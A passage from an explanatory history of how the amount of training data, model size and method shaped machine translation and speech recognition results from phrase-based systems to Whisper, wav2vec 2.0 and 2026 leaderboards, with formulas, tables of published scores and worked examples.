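IBM's mixture gave 0.2554 and 0.0091, so the ratio between the two words is similar. The new numbers aren't probabilities, because the scores of the words that follow "the laser" already add up to 1 and the unseen words push the total above that. This does little harm in translation, where the program only needs to compare candidates.

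In return, the computer has little to do except count and divide, and many machines can share that work. Brants, Popat and colleagues (2008) describe the procedure in a patent application of the same title. Suppose three machines hold the texts "a rose", "is a rose" and "a rose is a rose". Each counts its own words, and the program then merges the counts into four for "a", four for "rose" and two for "is". It counts longer sequences in the same way and sends all those that begin with the same two words to the same machine. One machine therefore holds the counts for both "the laser beam" and "the laser", and can divide the first by the second without data from the others. Sorting by the first word alone would overload the machine that received the sequences beginning with "the".

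As the amount of text grew, translations made with Stupid Backoff approached the quality of those made with Kneser-Ney smoothing. The extra data made the more sophisticated algorithm less necessary, much as Banko and Brill had found that combining several methods by vote helped with small collections and hurt with the largest. But using so much text depended on hardware. Even the web model of 2005 took up 1.5 terabytes, 15,000 times the memory that IBM's translation model had needed in 1993. Och's group found ways to save space, such as storing each probability in four bits and loading only the entries that a given text required, but no one could have used this much text on the workstations that trained Candide. Alexander Wissner-Gross later used Google's system as an example of a breakthrough that came only once its dataset was available, but the hardware had to become available too.

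Other groups also gained from web text. SRI's *Reranking Machine Translation Hypotheses With Structured and Web-based Language Models* reports an improvement of up to 1.6 BLEU points from using n-grams taken from as much as a trillion words together with language models that use grammatical structure. This combined figure does not show how much of the improvement came from the grammar.

At half a BLEU point per doubling, plain text alone could not have taken Google much further. Och put the score of human translators at about 63 for Arabic, ten points above his own system. Closing that gap would have taken twenty doublings of the plain text, or about a million times as much. Four doublings of the parallel text, from 150 million words to 2.4 billion, would have been enough if the gain per doubling had held. Even then the output might not have been as good as a person's, because on some tests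 machine translations had already scored above the human BLEU estimate although readers found them worse.

### Why each doubling adds about the same

Turchi, De Bie and Cristianini (2008), in *Learning Performance of a Machine Translation System*, used a large amount of computing to draw accurate learning curves for Moses, a phrase-based system. In a 2012 follow-up, Turchi and colleagues reported that each doubling of the parallel text added a constant amount to the score. They also found that the system translated sentences it had trained on much better than new ones. The difference shows how much the system lost from having too little training data. They estimated that closing this gap would take about 10¹⁵ sentence pairs.

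If all eight billion people in the world shared the work, each would have to translate 125,000 sentences. The total is too distant an extrapolation to take literally, since it is thirty doublings away even from a million sentence pairs. But it shows that a phrase-based system could not realistically reach its best performance through parallel text alone.

The cause is the way word frequencies are distributed. In any large text, a few words are very common and most are rare. As a rough rule, known as Zipf's law, the word in thousandth place occurs a thousandth as often as the word in first place. With a vocabulary of a million words, the word of rank r then makes up a share of about

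1 / (14.4 × r)

of the text, so a program has to read about 14.4 × r words to meet it once. After 14,400 words it has typically met words down to rank 1,000, and these make up 52% of ordinary text. After 28,800 words it has reached rank 2,000, which brings the share to 57%. After 57,600 it has reached rank 4,000 and 62%. Each doubling of the text adds about five percentage points, but the program has to learn 1,000 new words for the first five points and 2,000 for the next. Real texts follow the rule only approximately, and a system needs to see a word more than once to translate it well, but the logarithmic shape remains.

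Phrases are even rarer than the words in them. In the 2005 web model, about two thirds of the n-grams that Google counted occurred only once, and when Och's group left out the rare ones, translations seemed to get slightly worse. A phrase table also treats every form of a word as a separate item, so examples of "répondra" don't help the system translate "répondrait". IBM had the same problem with "manger", and Mercer's verb table was one solution. Och tried a much cruder one. When matching the words of parallel sentences, he cut every English word to its first four or five letters, so that "answer", "answers" and "answered" counted as the same word. The BLEU score didn't fall and may have risen slightly.

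## Neural machine translation, 2014 to 2022

Neural networks reduced the problem of rare phrases. A network represents each word as a list of several hundred numbers, and training gives similar lists to words that people use in similar ways. Examples of "ne répondra pas" (will not answer) can therefore help a network translate "ne mangera pas" (will not eat), even if the second phrase never occurred in its parallel text. Networks overtook phrase tables between 2014 and 2016. Researchers tested both methods on the same public collections, so several comparisons from this period hold the data fixed.

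### Encoder, decoder and attention

Developers of a phrase-based system separately build the word matching, the phrase table, the language model and the weights that combine them. A neural translator is a single network, and training adjusts all its parameters together.

The network has two halves. The encoder reads the source sentence word by word and after each word updates a list of numbers, h:

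hₜ = f(xₜ, hₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the list for the current word and f is a small network. The decoder then produces the translation one word at a time. At each step it assigns every word in its vocabulary a probability, which depends on the source sentence and the words produced so far. The decoder is therefore also a language model, but it learns only from the translated half of the parallel text.

In the earliest of these systems, the decoder received a single list of fixed length, whether the sentence had five words or fifty. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected that this was a bottleneck. Their remedy, attention, keeps a separate list hⱼ for every source word. Before each output word, a small network gives every source word a score eⱼ for its relevance. The program turns the scores into weights that add up to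 1, and passes the weighted sum of the lists to the decoder:

aⱼ = exp(eⱼ) / (exp(e₁) + … + exp(eₙ))

c = a₁h₁ + a₂h₂ + … + aₙhₙ

Suppose the decoder is about to write "eat" for "ne mangera pas", and the scores are 0 for "ne", 2 for "mangera" and 1 for "pas". The weights are then 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24, so most of what the decoder receives comes from "mangera". The weights serve roughly the same purpose as IBM's word-matching models, but the network learns them along with everything else.

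Bahdanau and colleagues trained networks with and without attention on the same 348 million words of English and French. Attention raised the BLEU score from 17.8 to 26.8, and longer training raised it to 28.5. A phrase-based system scored 33.3, but it also used 418 million words of untranslated text. The network's main weakness was its vocabulary of 30,000 words per language, because it wrote a placeholder for any other word. On sentences without words outside that vocabulary, it scored 36.2, against 35.6 for the phrase-based system.

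Later networks handled rare words fairly well by splitting them into pieces, so that "feud" might become "fe" and "ud". *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (Koehn and Knowles, 2017) compared a network of this kind with a phrase-based system of about the same overall quality. Of the German words that had never occurred in the training text, the network translated 60% correctly and the phrase-based system 53%. Many of these words were names that only needed copying.

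### Google's network and the Transformer

Google built a much larger network with attention for its translation service, using eight layers each in the encoder and decoder. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) reports tests of this network on public data from WMT, an annual translation conference with shared training texts and tests. The data contains about 5 million sentence pairs for English and German and 36 million for English and French.

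A year later another Google group introduced the Transformer, which drops the word-by-word reading and relies on attention throughout. Each word in a sentence gets three lists of numbers, a query q, a key k and a value v. The network replaces the list for word i with a weighted sum of the values of all the words, where the weight of word j is proportional to

exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d)

The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results, and d is the length of each list. A recurrent network reads word by word, so it needs thirty successive steps for a thirty-word sentence. A Transformer layer can process all the words at once, which suits graphics processors.

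The table gives BLEU scores on the 2014 WMT tests and the number of arithmetic operations used to train each system. The operation counts are estimates from *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017).

| System | English–German BLEU | Training cost | English–French BLEU | Training cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase-based | 20.7 | not stated | 37.0 | not stated |
| Google's network, 2016 | 24.6 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 39.9 | 1.4 × 10²⁰ |
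| Transformer, smaller | 27.3 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Transformer, larger | 28.4 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

In English–German translation, the larger Transformer scored 3.8 BLEU points more than Google's earlier network, using the same parallel text and the same amount of calculation. Few comparisons in the field isolate the effect of the method so well. The smaller Transformer also beat the earlier network, by 2.7 points, with a seventh of the calculation. By comparison, a neural system in Koehn and Knowles's English–Spanish experiment needed eight times as much parallel text to gain 3.7 points, from 27.4 to 31.1.

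The comparison with phrase-based systems is slightly less controlled. Their scores come from other groups, and the English–German score comes from a paper about language models built from a huge crawl of the web, so the phrase-based systems probably had more plain text than the network that beat them. Google's English–French score of 39.9 also includes a final stage of training aimed directly at BLEU, which raised the score by about a point, but human judges did not prefer the resulting translations.

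Google also asked people to rate its old and new production systems on sentences from Wikipedia and news sites, on a scale from 0 to 6. From English to Spanish, the phrase-based system averaged 4.89, the network 5.43 and human translators 5.50. Wu and colleagues reported that the network had cut errors by about 60% or more in six language directions, meaning that it closed that share of the gap in ratings between the phrase-based system and human translators. The figure exaggerates the improvement if the judges marked the human translations too low, which seems possible because those averaged well under 6. Google's training collections were 100 to 1,000 times larger than the WMT ones, and the paper doesn't state whether both production systems used the same text.

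These systems needed recent hardware. Training Google's network on the English–French data took about six days on 96 graphics processors. Training the larger Transformer took three and a half days on eight newer ones. Part of the improvement in method was a design that made better use of the chips.

### Turning plain text into paired data

Early neural translation systems did not use text in a single language, which phrase-based systems had in abundance. In *Improving Neural Machine Translation Models with Monolingual Data*, Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) found a simple way to use it, called back-translation. To improve a German-to-English system, they first trained an English-to-German one on parallel text. They used it to translate 4.2 million English sentences into German, paired each translation with its original, and added the pairs to the training data. The machine-translated German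 contains mistakes, but the network learns to produce English written by people.

On a 2015 test, a phrase-based system scored 29.3 and a network trained only on parallel text scored 26.7. Back-translation, which doubled the network's training pairs by adding machine translations of plain text, raised its score to 30.4. A fixed-data comparison limited to parallel text would therefore have favoured the network less than one that also allowed plain text.

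Back-translation helped even without new text. In a Turkish-to-English experiment with 320,000 sentence pairs, back-translating 3.2 million English sentences added 2.7 points on average. As a control, Sennrich and colleagues back-translated the English half of the parallel text they already had, which added 1.7 points. More than half of the benefit may therefore have come from showing the network several versions of the same input, which makes the examples harder to memorize.

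How the artificial sentences were produced also mattered. *Understanding Back-Translation at Scale* (2018) reports experiments with 5.2 million real English–German pairs and 24 million back-translated ones. Adding the back-translated pairs raised the average score over five tests from 31.0 to 31.8 when the reverse system always looked for the most probable translation, and to 33.5 when it picked each word at random according to its probability. The random versions were worse translations but more varied. With 226 million German sentences, the score on the 2014 test reached 35, compared with 30.9 for the real pairs alone.

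These results only partly fit the 2012 claim. Training the reverse system required human translations, but that system then produced most of the training examples by translating text that had no human translation.

### Where the learning curves cross

The better method depends on how much parallel text there is. Koehn and Knowles trained phrase-based and neural systems on English–Spanish collections, each twice as large as the last. They also gave some of the phrase-based systems a language model built from 2 billion words of plain text. The table shows some of the BLEU scores.

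| English words of parallel text | Phrase-based | Phrase-based with extra plain text | Neural |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million | 16.4 | 21.8 | 1.6 |
| 12.1 million | 23.5 | 27.9 | 22.4 |
| 24.1 million | 24.7 | 28.6 | 25.7 |
| 96.4 million | 26.9 | 29.6 | 29.2 |
| 192.9 million | 27.8 | 30.1 | 30.3 |
| 385.7 million | 28.4 | 30.4 | 31.1 |

Neural translation overtook the phrase-based system without extra monolingual text at about 15 million words of parallel text. It overtook the phrase-based system with extra monolingual text only somewhere between 96 and 193 million words. The extra text helped most when parallel text was scarce. It added 5.4 points to the phrase-based score with 0.4 million words of parallel text and 2.0 points with 385.7 million. The neural systems had no extra monolingual text, although they could have used it through back-translation.

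Neural networks trained on little parallel text could produce fluent translations with the wrong meaning. A network trained on 0.4 million words translated "A Republican strategy to counter the re-election of Obama" into Spanish about a coordinating body for the announcement of self-determination. Training on the wrong kind of text had a similar effect. A network trained on translations of the Koran rendered the German for "Look around you" as "Take heed of your own souls". Phrase-based systems tended to leave unfamiliar words in German, so readers could at least see that something was wrong.

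Two years later Sennrich and Zhang (2019), in *Revisiting Low-Resource Neural Machine Translation*, argued that the networks had done badly because researchers had set them up for large collections. They repeated the comparison on transcripts of German and English talks. With the older settings, the network did worse than the phrase-based system at every size they tried, up to 3.2 million words. They then made several changes, most of them already known, including splitting words into smaller pieces so that each occurred more often, and randomly dropping words and parts of the network during training to discourage memorizing.

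With 100,000 words of training data (about 5,000 sentences), tuning raised the network's score from 0 to 16.6, just above the phrase-based system's 15.9. With 3.2 million words, it raised the score from 25.7 to 32.8, while the phrase-based system scored 26.6. The amount of data at which the network overtook the phrase-based system had fallen from about 15 million words to 100,000 or fewer, although neither system had extra plain text. Tuning also helped more than quadrupling the data, since the tuned network scored 28.7 with 810,000 words, higher than the untuned one with 3.2 million.

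A learning curve therefore depends on how researchers configured the method, and poor settings can easily be mistaken for a need for more data. But the network's curve was still steeper than the phrase-based system's after tuning. Over the five doublings from 100,000 to 3.2 million words, the tuned network gained about 3.2 points per doubling and the phrase-based system about 2.1, so the better method made parallel text more valuable.

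### The slope of the curve

To predict how much more data would help, Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu measured learning curves for translation, speech, images and language models. In *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), they found that errors followed a power law, error = c × data^(−k), over a wide range. For translation, they trained a recurrent network with attention on up to 4.5 million German–English sentence pairs and measured the share of word pieces it predicted wrongly. Using the best network size for each amount of data, they estimated k at about 0.128.

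Doubling the data multiplies the error by 2^(−0.128), or 0.915, a cut of about 8.5%. Halving the error takes 2^(1/0.128), or about 225 times as much data. Starting from 4.5 million sentence pairs, that means about a billion pairs. Strictly, the law can apply only to the reducible error, the part that more data could remove. Some error will always remain, because a sentence has several good translations and no system can always predict which one the translator chose.

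The exponent is a projection from a fairly short curve, and it applies only if the network grows with the data. For networks of fixed size, Hestness and colleagues found steeper curves, with exponents of −0.30 and −0.36, that flattened as the networks ran out of capacity. Collecting more sentence pairs would therefore soon stop helping a group that lacked the hardware to train larger networks.

In the Baidu experiments, better designs moved the curve down but left its slope almost unchanged. The group tested only one design for translation, so this evidence came from other tasks. Two quite different language models had exponents near −0.066, and two speech recognizers had exponents near −0.299.

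### Model size, architecture and noise

Google researchers later studied these questions with Transformers and far more text. Ghorbani, Firat and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Machine Translation*, used 2.2 billion sentence pairs, enough that data was no longer the limit, and varied the size of the network up to about 3 billion adjustable numbers, or parameters. They measured loss, the logarithm of the perplexity, and found that it followed

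loss = a × Nₑ^(−p) × N_d^(−q) + L

where Nₑ and N_d are the sizes of the encoder and decoder, and L is the loss that no larger network would remove. More computing power thus lowered the loss without any new data.

Lower loss did not always bring better translations. As the networks grew, BLEU rose on test sentences originally written in the target language. On sentences originally written in the source language, as text that people want translated usually is, BLEU stopped rising at a certain network size and then fell, although the loss kept falling. A second automatic measure showed the same pattern.

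Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Data Scaling Laws in NMT*, varied the amount of data instead, from half a million to 512 million English–German pairs. For a network of a given size, their formula is

loss = a × (1/D + C)^p

where D is the number of pairs in millions and C is smaller for larger networks. For a Transformer with about 300 million parameters, a is 1.969, C is 0.057 and p is 0.285. The formula gives a loss of 2.00 with one million pairs, 1.07 with 16 million and 0.88 with 512 million. The first sixteenfold increase cuts the loss by 46%, and the next increase, thirty-two-fold, by only 18%. The change comes at around 1/C, or 18 million pairs, beyond which a larger network helps more than further data.

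The same exponent fitted three architectures: the usual Transformer, a Transformer without a separate encoder, and a hybrid with an older recurrent decoder. As long as data is the limit, the amount of extra data that makes up for a worse architecture is then a constant multiple:

(a₁ / a₂)^(1/p)

According to the fitted values, the hybrid needs about 8% more data than the usual Transformer and 43% more than the Transformer without an encoder. Noise in the training text could also increase the data needed. An unfiltered web collection needed about 80% more sentence pairs to match one from which a program had removed the bad translations. But when Bansal and colleagues deliberately damaged the text, some of the harm remained no matter how much data they added.

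This gives the claim some support. If new architectures only shift the curve, a group with ten times the data will usually beat a group whose better architecture is equivalent to 43% more data. Going from the Baidu experiment's 4.5 million sentence pairs to Google's 2.2 billion would cut the reducible error by about 55% if the exponent of −0.128 held over that whole range.

But a flat curve makes better methods valuable. With that exponent, a method that cuts the error by 10% is worth 2.3 times the data. To match it, someone with a million sentence pairs would need 1.3 million more, and Google would need almost 3 billion more, which may not exist. Bansal and colleagues also warn that the conclusion about slopes is limited to fairly similar networks, and the move from phrase tables to neural networks did make the curve steeper.

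The later experiments also showed that back-translated sentences were still less useful for training than the same number of sentences translated by people. Bansal and colleagues kept the German sentences the same and replaced only the human-made English with machine translations. While data was the limit, each doubling of it cut the loss by about 13%, compared with 17% for the real pairs. Ghorbani and colleagues found that networks trained only on back-translated text stopped improving with size at about 400 million parameters, close to the size of the network that had produced the text. They suspected that a network can't learn much more from artificial sentences than the network that produced them had learned, but they didn't test this.

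These results come from before general-purpose language models could translate well, and most concern one language pair at a time. In *Scaling Laws for Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, Fernandes, Ghorbani and colleagues (2023) trained networks on two pairs at once. Changing the share of each pair in the training mixture shifted the curve relating loss to network size, but again did not change its slope. Combining languages improved translation into English but made little difference to translation out of English. Every pair had at least 600 million sentences, so the experiment offers little guidance for languages with only a few thousand.

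## Speech recognition trained on thousands to millions of hours, 2015 to 2026

The groups competing on Switchboard had about 2,000 hours of transcribed telephone calls in 2004 and no more in 2017. Outside that competition, Baidu had 12,000 hours in 2015, OpenAI had 680,000 in 2022, and collections of speech without transcripts now run to millions of hours. Several groups trained the same recognizer on different amounts of speech, which gives learning curves over a much wider range of data than the Switchboard results do.

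### Deep Speech 2

In 2011, deep networks replaced only the part of a Switchboard recognizer that scores sounds. *Deep Speech 2* (Amodei, Anubhai and colleagues, 2015) describes a Baidu system in which one network turns sound directly into letters, with some help from a separate language model.

At each step the network gives a probability to every letter, to the space and the apostrophe, and to a "blank" that stands for no letter. The program reads off a word by merging repeated letters and then deleting the blanks. Over three steps, "no" can appear as "nno", "noo", "n·o", "·no" or "no·", where the dot is a blank. Training adjusts the network to maximize the total probability of all the strings that reduce to the correct transcript. As with IBM's algorithm of the 1970s, the transcripts need no timing marks. This method, called connectionist temporal classification, also removes the need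 for a pronunciation dictionary, one of the last hand-written parts of a recognizer.

Baidu used 11,940 hours of English speech, including 8,600 hours of its own recordings. People read aloud in 5,000 of those 8,600 hours. The other 3,600 began as long clips with unreliable transcripts. An earlier network aligned the transcripts with the audio and cut the clips into pieces of about seven seconds. A classifier then discarded pieces whose text seemed not to match the audio. This filtering lowered the error in the transcripts from 17% to 5% and kept more than half of the pieces.

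Baidu then trained one network design, with 68 million parameters, on random samples of the collection.

| Training speech (hours) | Word error rate, ordinary recordings (%) | Word error rate, noisy recordings (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 29.2 | 51.0 |
| 1,200 | 13.8 | 23.0 |
| 2,400 | 11.7 | 20.4 |
| 6,000 | 9.5 | 15.9 |
| 12,000 | 8.5 | 13.6 |

On ordinary recordings, each doubling of the training data cut the error rate by about 20% between 120 and 1,200 hours, and by about 14% between 1,200 and 12,000. On Switchboard, each doubling had cut it by only 5 or 6%. The most likely reason is that a network without a pronunciation dictionary has to learn English spelling from the transcripts, so it needs more of them and gains more from each.

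Better network design also lowered the error rate. A network with 38 million parameters and one recurrent layer had an error rate of 13.6%. Spreading the same number of parameters over seven recurrent layers, and rescaling the numbers that pass between them, lowered it to 9.5%. At a relative reduction of 14% per doubling of transcribed speech, Baidu would have needed about five times as much speech for the same gain. Enlarging a network from 18 million to 100 million parameters cut the error rate from 10.6% to 7.8%. Training one of these models took three to five days on the 8 or 16 graphics processors that Baidu used, and would have taken three to six weeks on one.

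### Whisper and transcripts from the web

Baidu made or bought most of its paired data, whereas OpenAI collected recordings that people had already posted on the web with transcripts, the kind of found data Halevy and colleagues had in mind. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes Whisper, the recognizer OpenAI trained on 680,000 hours of this data. The total includes 117,000 hours of speech in 96 languages other than English and 125,000 hours of foreign speech with an English translation.

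Many transcripts on the web are the output of other recognizers, and OpenAI did not want Whisper to learn their mistakes. Older recognizers often leave out whatever is hard to hear, such as commas, question marks, paragraphs and capitals. OpenAI's filters therefore removed transcripts that were entirely in capitals, entirely in lower case or without commas. Another program checked that the spoken language matched the written one. If the languages differed, OpenAI did not use the recording and transcript for transcription, but kept them as a translation example when the text was English. After training a first model, OpenAI listed the sources on which the model made the most errors, inspected the large ones by hand and removed the bad ones.

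These filters missed some errors. Whisper's collection had 9,000 hours labeled as Welsh speech with English translations, more than it had for French or Spanish. Most of it was English speech with English captions that the language detector had mistaken for Welsh.

Whisper takes in 30 seconds of sound and produces a string of symbols. The string begins with the language, or with a marker that nobody is speaking. The next symbols show whether the user chose a transcript or an English translation, and whether to include timestamps. The text follows, with punctuation and capitals. Timestamps, if included, give the start and end of each caption to the nearest fiftieth of a second. Earlier systems used separate programs for most of these jobs.

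OpenAI used a standard Transformer so that a new design would not confound the results. It trained a medium-sized version with 769 million parameters on random parts of the collection.

| Training speech (hours) | English, word error rate (%) | Many languages, word error rate (%) | Translation into English, BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,405 | 30.5 | 92.4 | 0.2 |
| 6,811 | 19.6 | 72.7 | 1.7 |
| 13,621 | 14.4 | 56.6 | 7.9 |
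| 27,243 | 12.3 | 45.0 | 13.9 |
| 54,486 | 10.9 | 36.4 | 19.2 |
| 681,070 | 9.9 | 29.2 | 24.8 |

For English, the first doubling of the training speech cut the error by 36% and the fourth by 11%. The last step increased the speech 12.5 times but cut the error by only one more percentage point, or about 3% per doubling. In the multilingual test, each doubling cut the error by about 20% up to 54,000 hours and by about 6% after that. Translation gained five or six BLEU points per doubling in the middle of the range, but only about 1.5 at the end.

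Radford and colleagues suggest that the gains flattened either because the model was too small and trained too briefly to use all the speech, or because more data could bring little further improvement. The first explanation probably accounts for part of the flattening, because Hestness and colleagues had found the same pattern in networks of fixed size. There may also have been few errors left to remove in English. On 25 recordings, professional transcribers' error rate was only a fraction of a percentage point lower than that of the largest Whisper model.

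The group also compared languages and found that error halved with every sixteenfold increase in a language's transcribed speech, a reduction of about 16% per doubling. This is weaker evidence than the table, since languages with little speech in the collection often also differ from the others in script or family. Hebrew, Telugu, Chinese and Korean all had higher error rates than expected from their hours of transcribed speech.

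The main benefit of the web data may have been its variety. On LibriSpeech, a test of clearly read audiobooks, Deep Speech 2 got 5.3% of the words wrong, against 5.8% for paid human transcribers. Amodei and colleagues suspected there was little room for further improvement on such speech, but others reduced the error rate to 1.4% within seven years. Recognizers trained on LibriSpeech did badly on other kinds of recordings, however. Radford and colleagues compared Whisper with one that had the same error rate on LibriSpeech, 2.7%. On 13 other sets of recordings, including meetings, telephone calls and speeches, Whisper made 16% to 75% fewer errors.

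More hours of training data did not always make up for a poorer match between that data and the test recordings. On Switchboard calls, Whisper's error rate was 13.8%, while IBM's 2017 recognizer, trained on 2,000 hours of calls like those in the test, had reached 5.5%. The two groups standardized their transcripts differently before scoring, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

### Learning from speech without transcripts

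In self-supervised training, a network learns from recordings with no transcript by predicting parts that are hidden from it. Such recordings are far easier to get than transcribed speech. They are neither paired data nor plain text, and the 2012 claim does not cover them.

Baevski, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *wav2vec 2.0*, introduced a widely used version at Facebook. The network converts the sound into a list of numbers every 20 milliseconds. The program hides about half of these lists, in runs that average 0.3 seconds, and a Transformer tries to work out from the rest what is missing. It does not have to reproduce the sound. The program also gives each stretch a code from a learned inventory of at most 102,400, and the Transformer only has to pick the right code for a hidden stretch out of 101, the other 100 coming from elsewhere in the same recording. Its probability of picking correctly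 is

P = exp(s/0.1) / (exp(s/0.1) + exp(s₁/0.1) + … + exp(s₁₀₀/0.1))

where s measures how similar its prediction is to the right code, on a scale from −1 to 1, and s₁ to s₁₀₀ measure the similarity to the wrong ones. If s is 0.8 and all the others are 0.3, P is 0.60. A blind guess would give 0.01. Training raises P, and to do that the network has to learn which sounds tend to follow which.

This network can't produce text yet, so the group fine-tuned it by training it further on a smaller set of transcribed speech. The table gives word error rates on LibriSpeech's clearer recordings for a network first trained on 53,200 hours of audiobooks without transcripts.

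| Transcribed speech | With a language model (%) | Without one (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 4.8 | 40.2 |
| 1 hour | 2.9 | 17.2 |
| 10 hours | 2.6 | 6.3 |
| 100 hours | 2.0 | 3.1 |
| 960 hours | 1.8 | 2.2 |

The result for ten minutes of transcribed speech, just 48 recordings, became famous, but it depended heavily on a language model trained on plain text. Without the language model, the same network got 40% of the words wrong. With 960 hours of transcripts, the language model made little difference, so text and transcripts could partly replace each other.

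Pretraining on untranscribed audio also reduced the need for transcripts by about nine tenths. A network of the same design trained only on the 960 transcribed hours had an error rate of 2.1% with a language model, slightly worse than the pretrained network with 100 transcribed hours. This is a favourable case, because the untranscribed recordings were audiobooks like those in the test, and few languages have 53,000 hours of them. The pretraining took 128 graphics processors more than five days.

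### A few transcripts in many languages

Google scaled this approach up in its Universal Speech Model. In *Google USM*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2023) pretrained a network with 2 billion parameters on 12 million hours of YouTube audio in more than 300 languages. They then fine-tuned it on 90,000 hours of audio with user-uploaded transcripts and 100,000 hours of English audio that a smaller recognizer had transcribed.

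On Wikipedia sentences read aloud in 62 languages, Whisper had an error rate of 36.6% and Google's model 12.5%, although Google had less transcribed speech outside English. The pretraining may not explain the whole difference, because Google had also spread its transcripts fairly evenly across languages, from 150 hours of Amharic to 3,500 of English. On American English YouTube videos, Google's model had an error rate of 14.4%, compared with 17.7% for Whisper, with about a hundredth of the human transcripts. However, Google's model also had the machine-made transcripts for this test and had trained on YouTube.

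Some of Google's other experiments changed one thing at a time. They measured the share of wrong characters in 102 languages after fine-tuning.

| Change | Before (%) | After (%) | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 to 2 billion parameters | 9.5 | 7.9 | 17% |
| 100,000 hours of audio in rarer languages added to 12 million | 7.9 | 7.4 | 6% |
| A better version of the pretraining task | 7.4 | 6.9 | 7% |

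The second row is striking because the new audio made the collection less than 1% larger. What it added was hundreds of new languages.

Meta's *Scaling Speech Technology to 1,000+ Languages* (Pratap, Tjandra and colleagues, 2023) used a transcribed collection less than half the size of the non-English part of Whisper's, but with eleven times as many languages. Most of it was religious recordings, a source that others had neglected and that exists in languages with hardly any other transcribed speech.

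Two years later, Meta's *Omnilingual ASR* (Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues, 2025) covered more than 1,600 languages. The researchers used the wav2vec 2.0 method to pretrain networks of up to 7 billion parameters on 4.3 million hours of audio. They report 120,710 hours of transcribed audio, but the collections they list add up to 177,700.

There was too little existing data for many of these languages, so Meta paid for new recordings in 348 of them. The plan was for ten native speakers per language to talk for an hour each, answering questions such as whether it is better to have a few close friends or many acquaintances. Some speakers wrote by hand, and typists elsewhere typed up their notes. A second firm checked samples in 206 languages and found that 20 had the wrong language label. The project produced 3,350 hours, compared with the 4.3 million hours without transcripts.

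One version of the system can also attempt to transcribe a language that wasn't in its training data, if a speaker supplies a few recordings with transcripts. It learned to do this by working from a few examples of each language that was in the data. Keren and colleagues say that it isn't yet as accurate as a recognizer properly trained on the language.

### Varying data, model size and compute

Most of these systems differ from one another in several ways at once. *OWLS* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2025) avoided this by training 13 models with the same design and settings on public speech in 150 languages. The models had 0.25 to 18 billion parameters and were trained on 11,250 to 360,000 hours of speech.

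Larger models did better on the same data. Average error on six English tests fell from 12.1% with 0.25 billion parameters to 6.3% with 9 billion. In the 50 languages with the least speech, under 35 hours each, average error fell from 59% with 1 billion parameters to 45% with 9 billion, which is still too high for most uses. A larger model made up for some of the missing transcripts, but not all. The collection had one hour of Japanese speech with English translations, and translation from Japanese stayed poor at nearly every size.

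To test the effect of data, the group kept the model at 1 billion parameters. More speech helped most languages, but Korean, Polish and Dutch hardly improved between 22,500 and 180,000 hours. They improved greatly when the group added 180,000 hours from a different source, YouTube. Cantonese got worse as the data grew, probably because the model confused it with the much larger amount of Mandarin. Chen and colleagues concluded that more data without more variety soon stops helping. At a fixed model size, training computation also predicted the error fairly well. Small models reached a given error rate with less computation, but large ones eventually reached lower error rates.

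The order of training can matter as much as the amount of data. Many recent recognizers join a speech network to a large language model, a network already trained on huge amounts of text. *Efficient Scaling for LLM-based ASR* (Mu, Shao and colleagues, 2025) compared training orders for such recognizers, using the same parts and the same 10,000 hours of Chinese speech. When the parts were connected first and the speech network was trained last, together with the rest, 10.4% of the characters were wrong. Training the speech network on its own before connecting it lowered the error to 8.2% and took half the computation. With the first order, going from 2,000 to 10,000 hours had cut the error from 15.8% to 10.4%, or about 16% per doubling of the data. Changing the order cut it by about 21%, somewhat more than a doubling did.

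### Kinyarwanda and Kikuyu

Anyone building a recognizer for a language with few recordings has to decide how many hours of speech to collect. Sunbird AI, a group that works on African languages, tested how much is needed for Kinyarwanda, the main language of Rwanda, in *How much speech data is necessary for ASR in African languages?* (Akera, Nafula and colleagues, 2025). The group fine-tuned Whisper large-v3, a later version of OpenAI's model with 1.55 billion parameters, on different amounts of transcribed speech.

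| Kinyarwanda speech (hours) | Word error rate (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 44.4 |
| 1 | 47.6 |
| 50 | 12.5 |
| 100 | 10.90 |
| 200 | 9.8 |
| 500 | 8.2 |
| 1,000 | 7.65 |
| about 1,400 | 7.1 |

If error = c × data^(−k), the figures for 100 and 1,000 hours give

k = log(10.90 / 7.65) / log(1,000 / 100) = 0.154

so the exponent is about −0.15, or 10% per doubling, and halving the error takes about 90 times as much speech. Starting from the full 1,400 hours, that would be some 126,000 hours, more than Whisper originally had for all languages other than English.

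The first 50 hours of Kinyarwanda recordings produced most of the improvement, but only because Whisper had already learned a great deal from other languages. Deep Speech 2, trained from scratch, still had a 29% error rate after 120 hours of English. The Kinyarwanda recordings also had little background noise, and the test recordings were of the same kind. The longer runs used more computation too, so the exponent doesn't completely isolate the effect of the data.

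The same group fine-tuned Whisper on 270 hours of Kikuyu, a Kenyan language related to Kinyarwanda. The average error was 30%, about three times the figure for Kinyarwanda with 200 hours. Akera and colleagues attributed much of this to bad transcripts, and found signs of them in 39% of the recordings with error rates of 40% or more. But their test also flagged very short transcripts with many errors, so it may have counted some of the recognizer's own mistakes. Even so, the gap between the two languages is a reason not to treat the Kinyarwanda table as a rule for how many hours any language needs.

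### Speech recognition in 2026

*Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) presents a public ranking of speech recognizers tested on the same recordings. On 27 March 2026 the ranking covered 86 systems. The table gives average word error rates for some of them. The European languages in the table are German, French, Italian, Spanish and Portuguese.

| System | English, short clips (%) | Five European languages (%) | English, long recordings (%) |
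|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere Labs Transcribe | 5.4 | 3.8 | 9.7 |
| Zoom Scribe v1 | 5.5 | – | – |
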